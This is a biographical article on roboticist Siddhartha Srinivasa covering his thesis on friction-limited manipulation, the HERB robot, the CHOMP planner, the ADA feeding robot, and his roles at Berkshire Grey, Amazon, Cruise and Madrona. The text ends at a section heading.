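# Siddhartha Srinivasa: a career in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and Amazon

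## Education and doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon

Siddhartha Srinivasa, usually called Sidd, is a roboticist and a professor of computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle. He works on robots that handle objects near and together with people. He trained at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, founded the Personal Robotics Lab there in 2005 and moved it to Seattle in 2017. Since 2014 he has split his time between universities and companies, so most of his posts overlap.

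| Years | Post | Overlapped with |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | Graduate student, Robotics Institute, Carnegie Mellon | – |
| 2005 to now | Founder and director, Personal Robotics Lab | All later posts |
| By 2008 to about 2011 | Research scientist, Intel, Pittsburgh | The lab |
| About 2011–2017 | Associate professor, Carnegie Mellon | The lab; Berkshire Grey from 2014 |
| 2014–2017 | Co-founder, Berkshire Grey (warehouse robots) | Carnegie Mellon |
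| 2017 to now | Professor, University of Washington | Amazon, Cruise, Madrona |
| 2018–2022 | Head of Robotics AI, Amazon | University of Washington |
| 2022–2025 | Distinguished engineer, Cruise (driverless cars) | University of Washington |
| 2025 to now | Venture partner, Madrona (venture capital) | University of Washington |

Most of these dates come from his University of Washington page and Madrona's profile, *Sidd Srinivasa*. His years at Intel are harder to date. ITPro's *IDF 2008* (2008) quoted him as an Intel research scientist. The slides of a 2011 talk, *Reconciling Geometric Planners with Physical Manipulation*, show his change of job, since the title slide appears three times, twice with his Intel title and then with "Associate Professor". His page gives 18 years at Carnegie Mellon, a figure that counts from his arrival as a student and includes the years when Intel employed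 him.

Srinivasa started in manipulation, which means moving objects by touching them, for example by grasping, pushing or carrying. Manipulation relies on motion planning, which computes a path that takes a robot from a start to a goal without collisions and within its physical limits. He later added human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, understand each other and share control. That later work includes legible motion, which lets a watcher infer the robot's goal early and correctly.

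Srinivasa's doctoral thesis was an early attempt to model how a robot's hand and the world act on each other. In the abstract of a 2017 seminar at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he argued that robots lack such a model. Factory robots manipulate objects faster than people, he pointed out, but they fail under even moderate clutter or uncertainty. A person steering the same hardware by remote control does remarkably well, so the hardware can't be the whole problem.

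Srinivasa received a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 1999. He entered Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute the same year, received a master's degree in 2001 and finished his doctorate in 2005. His advisers, Matthew Mason and Michael Erdmann, liked to do a lot with little hardware. In 1988 they had planned sequences of tilts for a tray that moved a loose part to one known position, wherever on the tray it started. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, dated September 5, 2005, Srinivasa thanks them for their "crazy ideas (a robot that moves paper with its wheels?!)", and one chapter of the thesis is about that robot.

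### Friction and motor limits

A robot that touches an object controls its own motion, but it controls the object only through the contacts. Under Coulomb's law of dry friction, a contact can carry a sideways force up to a fixed multiple, called the friction coefficient, of the force pressing the surfaces together. The forces a contact can carry, drawn as arrows, fill a shape called the friction cone. The surfaces slip if holding the contact would take a force outside this cone.

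Earlier methods first found the force that would move the object as desired, then commanded the robot to apply it. Srinivasa (2005), in *Control synthesis for dynamic contact manipulation*, grants that this approach is useful while the required forces and speeds stay within the robot's limits. Fast motion often pushes motors close to those limits, and then the robot may be unable to carry out the second step. Since around 1970, other researchers had computed the fastest motions of an arm with limited motors, but they ignored any friction the arm's load depended on. Kevin Lynch and Mason had combined the two approaches in 1999 for a robot with a single rotating joint, but Srinivasa wanted a method for a whole class of tasks.

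His opening example is a waiter who must move a wineglass as fast as possible. Only the speed of his limbs limits him if he grips the glass, but friction also limits him if the glass stands on a tray.

A simple example, with numbers that are not from the thesis, shows how much this can matter. If the friction coefficient is 0.3 and the glass slides before it tips, friction can accelerate the glass on a tray kept level at no more than 0.3 × 9.81, or about 2.9 m/s². The fastest way to cover a distance d from rest to rest with maximum acceleration a is to speed up for the first half and brake for the second, which takes 2√(d/a). An arm that can reach 10 m/s² would therefore take 0.63 seconds to move one metre on its own and 1.17 seconds with the glass on the tray, nearly twice as long.

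If the waiter's arm can accelerate at only 2 m/s², friction no longer limits the motion, and the trip takes 1.41 seconds. A planner that accounted only for friction would command 2.9 m/s², which is more than the arm can produce.

The two limits also interact. If the tray accelerates upward while it moves sideways, it presses harder on the glass, so friction allows a greater sideways acceleration. At an upward acceleration of 10 m/s², the sideways limit rises to 0.3 × (9.81 + 10), or about 5.9 m/s². The waiter can't sustain this, because he must also stop the tray rising, and the glass then presses less on the tray. On a chart of sideways against upward acceleration, the friction limit is a wedge that opens upward from the point of free fall. If each of the arm's two joints has the same limit, the motor limits form a square around zero. The waiter can use any acceleration where the wedge and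 the square overlap.

### The contact acceleration constraint

Srinivasa's first contribution generalizes that chart. Friction limits forces, the requirement that surfaces stay together limits velocities, and motor limits apply to the robot's joints, so he converts all three into limits on accelerations at the contact points.

For contacts that must not slip, the derivation is short. Object and robot have the same velocity at the contact, so Gᵀq̇ₒ = Jq̇ᵣ, where q̇ₒ is the velocity of the object, q̇ᵣ that of the robot's joints, and the matrices Gᵀ and J translate each into velocity at the contact. If this holds over an interval of time, its derivative holds too, which ties the accelerations together. Newton's laws supply the object's acceleration from the contact forces, gravity and the object's inertia M. Substituting one into the other gives

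Jq̈ᵣ + V ∈ GᵀM⁻¹G(F)

Here q̈ᵣ is the acceleration of the joints, V collects the terms that depend on gravity and current velocities, and F is the friction cone. On the right-hand side, G turns the permitted contact forces into forces and torques on the object, M⁻¹ turns those into accelerations of the object, and Gᵀ gives the acceleration at the contact. The result is also a cone. Motor limits bound q̈ᵣ on the left-hand side, and the overlap contains every joint acceleration that the robot can produce and the contact can sustain. Since the cone depends on the object's position and not on its speed, a planner can compute it once for each position and reuse it.

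Srinivasa points out that the constraint can't determine internal forces. For example, when two robot arms hold a box by pressing on it from either side, squeezing harder doesn't accelerate anything, so the squeezing forces drop out of the equation. It therefore can't show how hard the arms must squeeze to keep the box from falling. He suggests adding a force sensor or a model of how the arms and box deform.

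### Time-scaling and the standing block

Srinivasa's first technique for planning an object's motion from start to goal, time-scaling, borrows from earlier work on robot arms. The planner first picks a path, a sequence of positions with no timing attached, and then decides how fast to travel along it. However many joints the robot has, the second decision involves only two quantities, the system's position along the path and its speed. For each combination, the contact acceleration constraint sets a minimum and a maximum acceleration. To make a simple plan, the planner plots speed against position, working forward from the start under one acceleration and backward from the goal under another. The plan switches between the two accelerations where the curves meet. Srinivasa, Erdmann and Mason (2005) presented the constraint and this technique at a robotics conference in April 2005, in a paper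 with the same title as the thesis.

In the test problem, a wheeled robot has to stand up a block that leans on a step. It pushes with locked wheels, so that the wheel contact stays fixed while the block slides against the step in two places. No slow push works from the starting position Srinivasa studied. Depending on its direction, a force from the wheels tips the block off its base, leaves it stuck or slides it backward. Fast motion can work. In one computed case, with the wheels low on the block, the robot could push forward and then brake. In another, with the contact higher up and the block starting at 60 degrees, every permitted initial acceleration pointed backward, so the solution was to pull the block back first and then push it quickly forward until it stood.

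More friction between the wheel and the block widened the range of possible motions, but more friction between the block and the step narrowed it. At a block-step friction coefficient of about 1.2, there was no solution from starting angles of 0.8 radians (46 degrees) or less.

The block was an easy case for the method because the required contacts left only one path to follow. If the wheel contact can slide too, the planner must also choose how it slides. Srinivasa acknowledges that this choice could be as hard as the original problem, and that a planner might spend a long time picking paths only to find that none of them can be given a workable timing.

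### Task and shape decomposition

His second technique uses the fact that constraints often involve only some of the variables that describe a system. He calls those variables the shape freedoms and the rest the task freedoms. A controller keeps the shape freedoms within bounds, while an ordinary planner or a person with a joystick steers the task freedoms. This priority is sensible because a glass that starts to slide on a tray may be impossible to save, whereas a tray that ends up a few centimetres off is only a nuisance.

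The test on a real machine used the Mobipulator, the paper-moving robot mentioned in the acknowledgements. It has four separately driven wheels and no steering. Two wheels must stay on a sheet of paper and two on the desk while the robot moves the sheet. Whether they do depends only on the robot's two position coordinates and angle relative to the paper, so these three variables are the shape freedoms. The position and angle of the paper on the desk are the task freedoms, and a user can draw any path for the paper to follow.

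But moving the paper also shifts the robot relative to it. Srinivasa showed that if the user dictates the paper's speed as well as its path, the controller can't always keep the wheels in place. Letting the controller choose the speed restores full local control (the ability to reach every nearby state quickly without wandering far) if it can also back the paper up along the path, but not if it can only move the paper forward.

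In the tests, the robot moved the paper around a hexagon eight times as wide as itself, turning the sheet 60 degrees at each corner. Without a camera, it finished up to 16 cm and 27 degrees off target because its wheels slipped on the paper. With an overhead camera correcting the motion, it stayed within 4.6 cm and 4 degrees of the path. The backing-up manoeuvre was much less reliable, failing in all 15 trials without the camera and working in 10 of 15 with it. It took 18 repetitions and about a minute. The mathematical guarantee that the manoeuvre exists assumes that the wheels don't slip.

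In the glass-and-tray problem, now called the waiter's problem, Srinivasa set a harder task than carrying the glass. The glass, modelled as a block, lies on its side, and the tray must tip it upright by moving horizontally and vertically, without tilting or letting the contact slip. The block's position and velocity together make six variables, but the constraint involves only its angle and rate of rotation. Planning in two dimensions instead of six greatly reduces the computation, particularly for the feedback controller, which he computed by dynamic programming, a method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

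This problem also supports the premise of the thesis. In the state he plots as an example, friction sets the block's lowest possible angular acceleration and the motors set the highest, so a planner that ignored either would get the range wrong. With a limit of 5 or 7 m/s² on each joint, the robot is too slow to stand the block up. Stronger motors leave some freedom in how the tray moves, and he computed a family of tray motions that tip the block in 2.5 seconds with exactly the same rotation. He writes that a person controlling the tray with two joysticks would almost certainly drop the glass. If the same person controlled only the remaining freedom, within its computed limits, any choice would keep the contact intact.

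The decomposition gains little or nothing if the constraints involve all or nearly all of the variables. Srinivasa identified a class of systems where it does help, those in which the robot's motion doesn't fully determine the object's, as when a block can still rotate about the point where the tray touches it. Even there, success depends on describing the system in the right variables, and he had no automatic way to find them. The user also can't choose which degrees of freedom are unconstrained.

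Other limits come from the model of friction. His general constraint holds in three dimensions, but his efficient computations rely on two-dimensional contact, where the friction cone has straight edges. Coulomb's law can also allow several motions for the same command. To be certain which one will occur, a planner would have to rule out the others, and he left open how to do that without checking them all.

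In the last chapter, Srinivasa applied the constraint to walking, since keeping a foot from slipping on the ground is much like keeping a hand from slipping on an object. He worked out the permitted accelerations for a simple two-legged walker standing on a moving palm. He did not compute a best gait, because nobody had settled what "best" should mean. The walker that used the least energy took tiny steps on tiptoe, and the one with the longest stride came dangerously close to slipping.

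## The Personal Robotics Lab at Intel, Carnegie Mellon and Washington

After his doctorate, Srinivasa moved from studying single contacts to working on whole robots for the home. He began this work at Intel's research laboratory on the Carnegie Mellon campus. eWeek reported that Intel scientists and university researchers there shared a robot as a test bed. *HERB* (Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues, 2009) lists him as a research scientist at Intel Research Pittsburgh, an adjunct faculty member at the Robotics Institute and one of the principal investigators of the Personal Robotics project. He writes on his University of Washington page that he led Intel's robotics research, though Dave Ferguson, the paper's second author, also co-led the Personal Robotics project.

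Srinivasa dates the founding of the Personal Robotics Lab to 2005, several years before he had a regular faculty post. In its early years the lab was in practice a partnership between Intel and Carnegie Mellon. *HERB* lists ten authors, three from Intel and seven from Carnegie Mellon. In 2010 the blog of ROS, an open-source robot software project, credited Intel with building the robot in collaboration with the Robotics Institute. Srinivasa was still at Intel in 2011, when he, Cakmak and colleagues published *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs*. By July 2012, when Srinivasa, Berenson and colleagues described the next robot in *HERB 2.0*, both he and the lab had a Carnegie Mellon address. So he joined the full-time faculty in 2011 or the first half of 2012.

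### HERB fetches a bottle of juice

The shared robot was HERB, the Home Exploring Robot Butler. *The Robotic Busboy*, a 2008 paper by Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues, presented HERB's forerunner, which used a mobile base and a separate fixed arm to load a dishwasher rack. HERB carried its arm, cameras and a laser scanner on a Segway base, and ordinary PCs did most of its computation over a wireless link. At an Intel open house in October 2008, visitors chose an item on a screen, such as a bottle of juice, and HERB fetched it from a cabinet or refrigerator.

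While driving, HERB located itself by comparing laser readings with a map. Reaching into a refrigerator required more accuracy, so the team put up more than 20 checkerboards around the kitchen and used a camera to work out the robot's position from them to within 5 millimetres. Each measurement took 10 to 30 seconds, and the checkerboards made the kitchen look unnatural. The team eventually stopped using them and accepted that HERB would sometimes miss an object or a door.

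HERB found the bottle using a model the team had built from several photographs. Software matched small distinctive patches in the camera image to the model and calculated the bottle's position and orientation from the matches. The average position error was 0.67 cm. In a separate test, HERB tried 25 times each to lift a soda can, a rice box, a juice bottle and a notebook, each placed alone on a table, and succeeded in 91% of attempts. The method needs printed or patterned surfaces, which many kitchen objects lack.

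A refrigerator door's handle moves along a fixed arc, and a hand that grips it rigidly must follow that arc almost exactly or strain against it. HERB closed its fingers loosely around the handle, so that the handle could shift but not slip out. The team calculated that this "caging" grasp enlarged by 500% the region from which an arm with six joints could open a door.

For the bottle, the planner accepted any of a range of hand positions as a goal. It then grew two branching trees of random arm positions, one from the arm's current position and one from the goal, until they met. It discarded positions in which the arm would hit something. When the contents might spill, it also adjusted each new position to keep the container upright. Planning such a path for a water pitcher took less than five seconds. Onboard controllers then moved the arm along the path, and HERB held on to the object until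 it sensed someone pulling.

None of this planning used the mechanics of Srinivasa's thesis. HERB's planners ignored friction and forces because the team had tried physics simulation and found it slow and inaccurate. As a result, HERB's fingers often jammed in the refrigerator handle and stalled the arm, and the team judged doors the hardest task. A typical run included 25 seconds of driving between two points, 15 to 30 seconds to fix the robot's position, 45 seconds for the door and 30 seconds to pick up the object.

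Four months earlier the arm, bolted to a platform, had loaded more than 400 coffee mugs into a rack in one day and failed only six times, but those mugs were black plastic and stood upright on pedestals. In the kitchen the robot also had to drive and deal with doors and clutter, which caused most of the trouble.

HERB 2.0 cost about $500,000, had two arms and carried its main computers on board. In September 2010 it spent about six hours taking full bottles to visitors and collecting empties, which it weighed to check that they were empty. It needed human help two or three times an hour and nearly always asked for it. Its planning also took physics into account again. In a push-grasp, HERB swept its open hand across the table so that the bottle slid or rolled into it, which made up for errors in the camera's estimate of where the bottle was. The planner calculated beforehand how far to push.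 HERB used no sensor feedback during the push, so the planner had to allow for the worst case, and the hand sometimes pushed much further than necessary.

Some of the lessons were about how people behave around robots. The team gave HERB 2.0 one navigation program that followed fixed virtual rails and another that could plan a way around obstacles. The rails worked better in a crowd because HERB stopped and honked, and people moved aside. With the planner, HERB stayed still or kept switching between routes. In a study with 24 people, Cakmak and Srinivasa's team found that handovers went most smoothly when the robot carried the object close to its body and then clearly extended its arm. When the robot held the object out early, people tended to reach for it too soon.

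### How CHOMP improves a path

A tree of random positions usually yields a path that avoids collisions but wanders and jerks, so programmers add a second stage to smooth it. In the 2009 paper *CHOMP* (Covariant Hamiltonian Optimization for Motion Planning), Ratliff, Zucker, Bagnell and Srinivasa showed that the smoothing stage can often find a collision-free path without the tree. CHOMP starts with a straight line between the arm's first and last positions, even if that line goes through a table, and improves it step by step.

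The program divides the path into waypoints and gives the whole path, ξ, a cost:

U(ξ) = f_prior(ξ) + f_obs(ξ)

The first term measures how rough the motion is, and the second measures how close the arm comes to obstacles. To calculate the second, the program computes in advance a three-dimensional grid that holds the distance d from each point to the nearest obstacle surface, with negative values inside obstacles. A point on the arm has no penalty if it is further away than a safety margin ε. Within the margin the penalty is (d − ε)²/(2ε), and inside an obstacle it is ε/2 − d. The penalty keeps rising with depth, so even a point inside a table has a direction in which it falls. The program adds up the penalty over distance travelled rather than time, since otherwise it could reduce the total by moving the arm quickly through an obstacle.

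At each step the program computes the gradient g, which gives the direction in which each waypoint should move to raise the cost fastest. Ordinary gradient descent would move each waypoint the opposite way. CHOMP first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix A, which measures roughness:

ξₖ₊₁ = ξₖ − (1/λ) A⁻¹gₖ

The number λ sets the size of the step. An example, not from the paper, shows what A⁻¹ does. Suppose a path has five waypoints between fixed ends, A penalizes only differences between neighbours, and only the third waypoint touches an obstacle. Ordinary gradient descent moves only that waypoint and leaves a spike in the path. CHOMP moves the five waypoints in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3 : 2 : 1, so the whole path bends away from the obstacle.

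CHOMP needs an extra rule for thin obstacles. If an arm passes through a tabletop, CHOMP pushes the part above the tabletop up and the part below it down, which drags the arm further through. CHOMP therefore works outward from the base of the arm and ignores everything beyond the first collision. Because the base is always clear of obstacles, the remaining pushes tend to move the arm back out.

Ratliff and colleagues tested this on 105 problems, made by pairing 15 arm positions from household tasks such as taking an item from a cupboard. CHOMP found a collision-free path for 99 of them, typically within about three seconds of computing. Ordinary gradient descent could not move the paths clear of the obstacles. When CHOMP succeeded, a straight line was on average a slightly better starting point than a path from a random tree. The six failures reflect a limit of every such method, which can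 settle on a path that any small change would make worse, although a good path exists elsewhere.

Srinivasa's group later let the program adjust the end of the path as well, since a robot can usually grasp a bottle in many ways. After training on earlier problems, the program could choose a starting goal that brought the final cost within 8% of the best available. The journal paper *CHOMP* (2013) later gave a full account of the method, and *Using CHOMP Planner* documents it as an option in MoveIt, a widely used planning software package.

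### The Oreo and the move to Seattle

HERB's best-known task was separating an Oreo cookie from its cream in a 2013 promotional video for the brand. Srinivasa told GeekWire (2017) that the cookie was the most delicate object the lab had handled, and that he was excited because nobody had built HERB for the task. Its general-purpose software for perception, planning and control carried over. Four years after the video, he said HERB still succeeded only about three times in ten and called the problem "still wide open". His figure is a better guide to what HERB could do than the video, which needed only one good take.

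According to WinStep Forward's *Siddhartha Srinivasa*, he led the HERB effort within the Quality of Life Technologies center, which the National Science Foundation funded. A Robotics Institute biography also lists him as a principal investigator in ARM-S, a robotic manipulation programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and on the team that entered the robot CHIMP in the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

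In 2017 he left for the University of Washington, where he became the Boeing Endowed Professor in Computer Science & Engineering. His whole team of more than a dozen students and researchers went with him. Carnegie Mellon had about 250 robotics experts, and his lab was the largest there. Srinivasa told GeekWire that he left partly because in such a large institute you tend to stay "in your own little silos", and he wanted to work across disciplines. In Seattle the medical school and the biomechanical engineers were just across campus. He had also said, in UW CSE's *Senior faculty hires Sidd Srinivasa and Michael Taylor*, that he meant to make the university "the best in the world in robotics".

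### Feeding people with ADA

The Assistive Dexterous Arm (ADA) project, which began in Pittsburgh, developed a robot that helps people who can't feed themselves to eat. According to the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), the lab first succeeded in feeding someone a marshmallow from a fork, then progressed to fruit salad and later whole meals.

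Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that about 1.8 million Americans needed help eating in 2010 because of a disability. Many feel rushed or like a burden. Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed by a spinal injury and helped design the system, had for a long time let only his mother feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me".

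The current system uses a commercial arm with six joints, which attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. It costs about $50,000, against less than $9,000 for the simpler feeding robots on the market, which can't detect food or faces. A bite goes as follows:

1. The user looks at a live picture of the plate in a web app and selects a point on the food. An image model proposes three outlines of the piece, and the user picks one.
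2. The software chooses one of seven ways to use the fork: three basic ones, the same three with the fork tilted back during the lift, and one derived from data on how people pick up food. Each has an approach, a movement in the food and a lift. The software keeps adjusting its choices as it learns which ones succeed.
3. The arm moves to a resting position and waits until the user wants the bite.
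4. A camera on the arm finds the user's face, and the fork travels in a straight line to the mouth. If the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, roughly the weight of 100 grams, the arm stops.

The third step concerns timing. In 2017, Srinivasa said that nobody wants a robot that "keeps shoving food into your mouth", and that he hoped for one that understood the rhythm of conversation. ADA uses a simpler method and by default lets the user decide when to continue. Users can also have it continue automatically, for instance as soon as the camera finds a face.

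The lab tested ADA outside the laboratory in 2024. The participants in the first study were five people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, and Jonathan Ko, a friend of Schrenk's who also worked on the design. Each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Researchers cut up the food beforehand.

| User | Way of operating the app | Median time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Usability grade |
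|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Voice | 2 min 26 s | 15 of 19 | D |
| Participant 2 | Stylus | 1 min 10 s | 24 of 37 | C |
| Participant 3 | Stylus | 1 min 0 s | 31 of 45 | F |
| Participant 4 | Touch | 1 min 10 s | 30 of 34 | A+ |
| Participant 5 | Touch | 1 min 15 s | 23 of 29 | B+ |
| Jonathan Ko | Mouth joystick | 1 min 41 s | 14 of 18 | A |

The university put the success rate for main dishes at around 80%, the level that users in an earlier study had considered good enough. In the table, 137 of 182 attempts across all foods succeeded, or 75%. Once a bite was on the fork, ADA nearly always brought it to where the user could eat it. It was slow compared with people without disabilities, who take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. The first participant had an even slower version, and people who operate an app by voice or mouth can't do so while chewing. Researchers had to step in 24 times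 over the six meals, for example to move a plate or restart a program. The man who gave the F could already feed himself with his own technique and thought the robot would be more useful to others.

The second study took place in Ko's home, where he ate ten meals with ADA over five days. The lab had planned the first home trial for Schrenk, who died in 2023, some months before it was due. Ko managed to feed himself at all ten meals, but he sometimes had to help the robot. At five of the meals, it picked up at least 80% of the bites without his steering it, and at six it brought at least 80% to his mouth unaided.

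Light caused much of the trouble. Reflections from Ko's forehead confused the face detector until a caregiver put a cap on him, and at some meals he didn't trust the robot near his eyes. He worked around this by setting the resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, then pressing one button to steer the last stretch. Ko's week is good evidence for Nanavati and colleagues' conclusion that such a robot needs settings and manual controls as much as it needs better automation.

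The study is weaker evidence that other people would want the robot. Ko had helped design it and is an author of the paper, and researchers were there to set it up at every meal. He ate while watching television, while a caregiver ate with him, and while a caregiver did the laundry, but he could not work while eating because the robot took too much attention. One caregiver found that the robot had "too many limits" for Ko's diet, and Ko thought caregivers might reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if setup took too long. Still, he called it "weirdly empowering" to eat at his own pace, even if the meal took three times as long.

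A robot with a fork also cannot serve soup, cereal or yogurt. In March 2026, *Study in Spoons*, by Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues, described ADA with a spoon and an added two-joint wrist that keeps the spoon level. In their trials with pecans, the robot kept scooping from the same spot until it had dug a pit and the spoon came up nearly empty. Yogurt stuck to the underside of the spoon and dripped later, and the new wrist's motors bumped against the soup bowl. Keeping the spoon level also made the robot take odd detours, some of them over the user's head.

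No disabled user has eaten with the spoon in this work. The team showed videos to one man with quadriplegia, who had used the fork version. He expected a spoon to feel safer than a fork, but said he "would have kill-switched immediately" when he saw the overhead movements. CHOMP was designed to correct this kind of erratic though collision-free motion. The team plans to train the robot to keep to a few safe, familiar paths, and to move the bowl closer to the user's face.

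Srinivasa still leads the lab, where feeding is one of several lines of work. According to the lab, one of his doctoral students, Sidharth Talia, runs MuSHR, a project built around small self-driving race cars. Srinivasa has also led work in RACER, a DARPA programme on fast off-road driving. His recent papers on manipulation include *RoboEval* (2025), on how to evaluate robots that handle objects.

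## Industry work at Berkshire Grey, Amazon and Cruise, and his public views

In 2014, while still running his lab at Carnegie Mellon, Srinivasa joined the founding group of Berkshire Grey, which automates the storing, picking, packing and sorting of goods in warehouses to fill customers' orders. He calls himself a "first-wave founder". The company names Tom Wagner as its founder. The CMU Robotics Institute's *RI Seminar* announcement for a talk on the company by Matthew Mason, Srinivasa's former adviser, gives 2013 as the founding year.

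Srinivasa explained Berkshire Grey's business idea in Madrona's *Robotics Expert Sidd Srinivasa on Trends and What’s Ripe for Innovation*, a podcast from between mid-2021 and mid-2023. Other robotics firms sold a single machine, such as an arm that picks items, which someone then had to connect to the warehouse's software. He said these firms were failing because connecting the arm was much harder than building it. Berkshire Grey instead asked the customer for an empty space. Trucks would bring goods in, packages would come out, and Berkshire Grey alone would decide what happened in between. At first people did much of the work, and robots could take over one step at a time without the customer noticing a difference. But customers had to invest heavily in a company they didn't yet trust, and it took a long time before they would explain what they needed.

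Both that podcast and UC Irvine's *Dean's Distinguished Lecture* (2023) wrongly describe Berkshire Grey as listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Berkshire Grey (2021) announced that its shares would trade on Nasdaq from July 22, 2021, after a merger with a listed shell company. Srinivasa had left by then. In March 2023, Berkshire Grey (2023) agreed to sell SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, all the shares that SoftBank didn't already own, for about $375 million. The company had been valued at $2.2 billion when it listed, according to *Berkshire Grey (BGRY) to Be Acquired by SoftBank at $1.40 Per Share* (Clayton, 2023). It still operates as a wholly owned subsidiary, and in October 2026 Berkshire Grey (2026) released new software for running robots and coordinating warehouse work.

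### Robotics AI at Amazon

Several companies tried to hire Srinivasa as he was finishing at Berkshire Grey. He asked each of them why it needed robots, he recalled in Amazon Science's *Amazon Robotics AI leaders believe now is a 'particularly good time'*. Several said, more or less, that they wanted to "solve AI", a reason he found tenuous. Amazon could point to a direct connection between robots and its business. According to *Deployed*, a podcast by the robotics company Cobot, the show's host, Brad Porter, recruited him.

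Srinivasa founded Amazon's Robotics AI organization in 2018 and led it until 2022. UC Irvine puts its size at about 400 people. According to CPS-VO's *Ask Me Anything with Siddhartha Srinivasa*, it was responsible for the fulfillment centres' object-handling robots, self-driving robots, and AI that relies on people for part of its work.

He kept his chair at the University of Washington throughout. The university and Amazon set up a joint Science Hub (Holtz, *UW and Amazon announce creation of the Science Hub*). Amazon initially gave $1.9 million for doctoral fellowships, joint research and events, and Joshua Smith, another professor at the university, became the hub's first director. Srinivasa's organization, Robotics AI, was the hub's first partner at Amazon, so it was helping to choose research problems for the university where he was also a professor. Smith saw this as a benefit, because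 real-world problems were becoming scarce for academic roboticists.

### Why warehouse robots meet unfamiliar objects

In Amazon Science's *Robotics at Amazon* in 2022, Srinivasa said the main technical difficulty was the variety of items his robots had to handle. There were more than 20 million kinds, and the number grew by several hundred thousand every day. Tye Brady, Amazon's chief technologist for robotics, stressed in the same interview that Amazon controls its buildings and can "set the rules of the road". Amazon has much less control over what people buy, however.

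Learned models are vulnerable to covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs they receive in use and those they were trained on. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of glossy envelope makes up 1% of the training images but 10% of what arrives on the conveyor. If the model misses 20% of these envelopes and 1% of everything else, its error rate is 1.2% on the training images and 2.9% on the conveyor. The error rate rises because the envelopes are ten times as common, although the model itself hasn't changed.

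Srinivasa added that covariate shift often makes a model "unreasonably overconfident". A typical classifier divides its confidence among the categories it knows, so it can give an unfamiliar object a high score for the wrong category. Its confidence is therefore an unreliable way to detect such errors. Amazon's teams built separate "watchdogs" that compare incoming data with the training data and detect when the two have diverged.

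The next step, which he called importance sampling, picks out what has changed so that the team can retrain the model on it. In the textbook version, each training example x gets a weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

where the two terms are how common such examples are in use and in training. The glossy envelopes would get a weight of 10 and everything else about 0.9, so that training counts each error as often as it would occur at work. This fails if the envelopes never appeared in training, because the bottom of the fraction is then zero. The team has to collect new images, and people have to label them.

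The last step sends the retrained model to other robots. Srinivasa described a picking robot that detected it was struggling with a new type of package. After the retraining, robots elsewhere received the new model, some of them before the package had reached their sites. He gave no date or place, so the story illustrates the method but is little evidence of how often it works. He wanted such a system because a company with thousands of robots can't employ thousands of engineers to look after them.

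Sharing a model can also spread a mistake. Srinivasa warned that a new model might change how a robot brakes and wear out its ball bearings two months later. Amazon tries changes on a small part of its fleet first, but a short trial wouldn't catch that kind of damage.

### The Robin sorting arm

Robin is a robotic arm that takes packages from a jumbled pile on a conveyor, scans them and puts each on a small wheeled robot, which carries it to the right loading dock. Because it moves packed goods, it handles less variety than a robot that picks individual products. Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it* describes software that divides the camera image into separate packages, chooses one, plans the approach and decides how many of eight suction cups to use. Robin may lift two packages at once if it uses too many cups, or drop its package if it uses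 too few.

Robin's vision software started from models that could already recognize edges and surfaces. Researchers then outlined boxes, envelopes and labels in thousands of images and trained the software on them. Even people had trouble telling apart white envelopes piled on top of each other. Once Robin became fairly accurate, the team had few mistakes to learn from and at first had to imagine how it might fail.

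In regular use, the system automatically sends images to human annotators when its confidence is low, and their labels go into the next round of training. Key parts of the vision system retrain twice a week. The low-confidence filter has the weakness Srinivasa described: it misses images about which the model is confident and wrong. Robin partly makes up for this by monitoring what happens after each grasp. If it has put two envelopes on one wheeled robot, for instance, it tries to correct the mistake or calls a person.

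Jeremy Wyatt, a manager of applied science at Amazon, said that in six months the company halved the number of packages that Robin's vision system couldn't pick and cut the system's errors by a factor of ten. These are Amazon's own figures, and it published neither the starting rates nor a comparison with robots that hadn't had the same retraining. Engineers were also tracing and fixing the causes of individual failures, so retraining may not explain all of the improvement. Even small error rates matter because the fleet sorted well over a million items a day. At 99.9% accuracy, which the researchers considered too low, it would make more than 1,000 mistakes daily.

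A shared model can't handle some faults. For example, images from the rest of the fleet won't help a robot with a torn suction cup. In 2022, Amazon's scientists hadn't settled whether each robot should also adapt on its own.

### Cruise and Madrona

In November 2022, Srinivasa moved to Cruise, the driverless-car company controlled by General Motors. Cruise had raised $10 billion and was valued at more than $30 billion when he joined. He wrote that he wanted to "exponentially scale autonomous mobility", GeekWire reported at the time. As a distinguished engineer, he advised Cruise's leaders on large engineering projects, and GeekWire credits him with helping to redesign the software that drove the cars.

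Cruise never reached that scale. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. Neither GeekWire's nor Madrona's account of Srinivasa's job connects him with the accident or the company's response.

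In 2025 he became a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle investment firm. According to Madrona, he helps choose investment themes, assesses and advises robotics companies, and strengthens the firm's ties with the University of Washington, where he remains a professor. He has a financial interest in some of the fields he discusses in public. For example, he told GeekWire in 2025 that monitoring greenhouses was a promising use of robotics, and he sits on the board of Zordi, a former student's company that grows strawberries with robots.

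### The last-mile problem and humanoid robots

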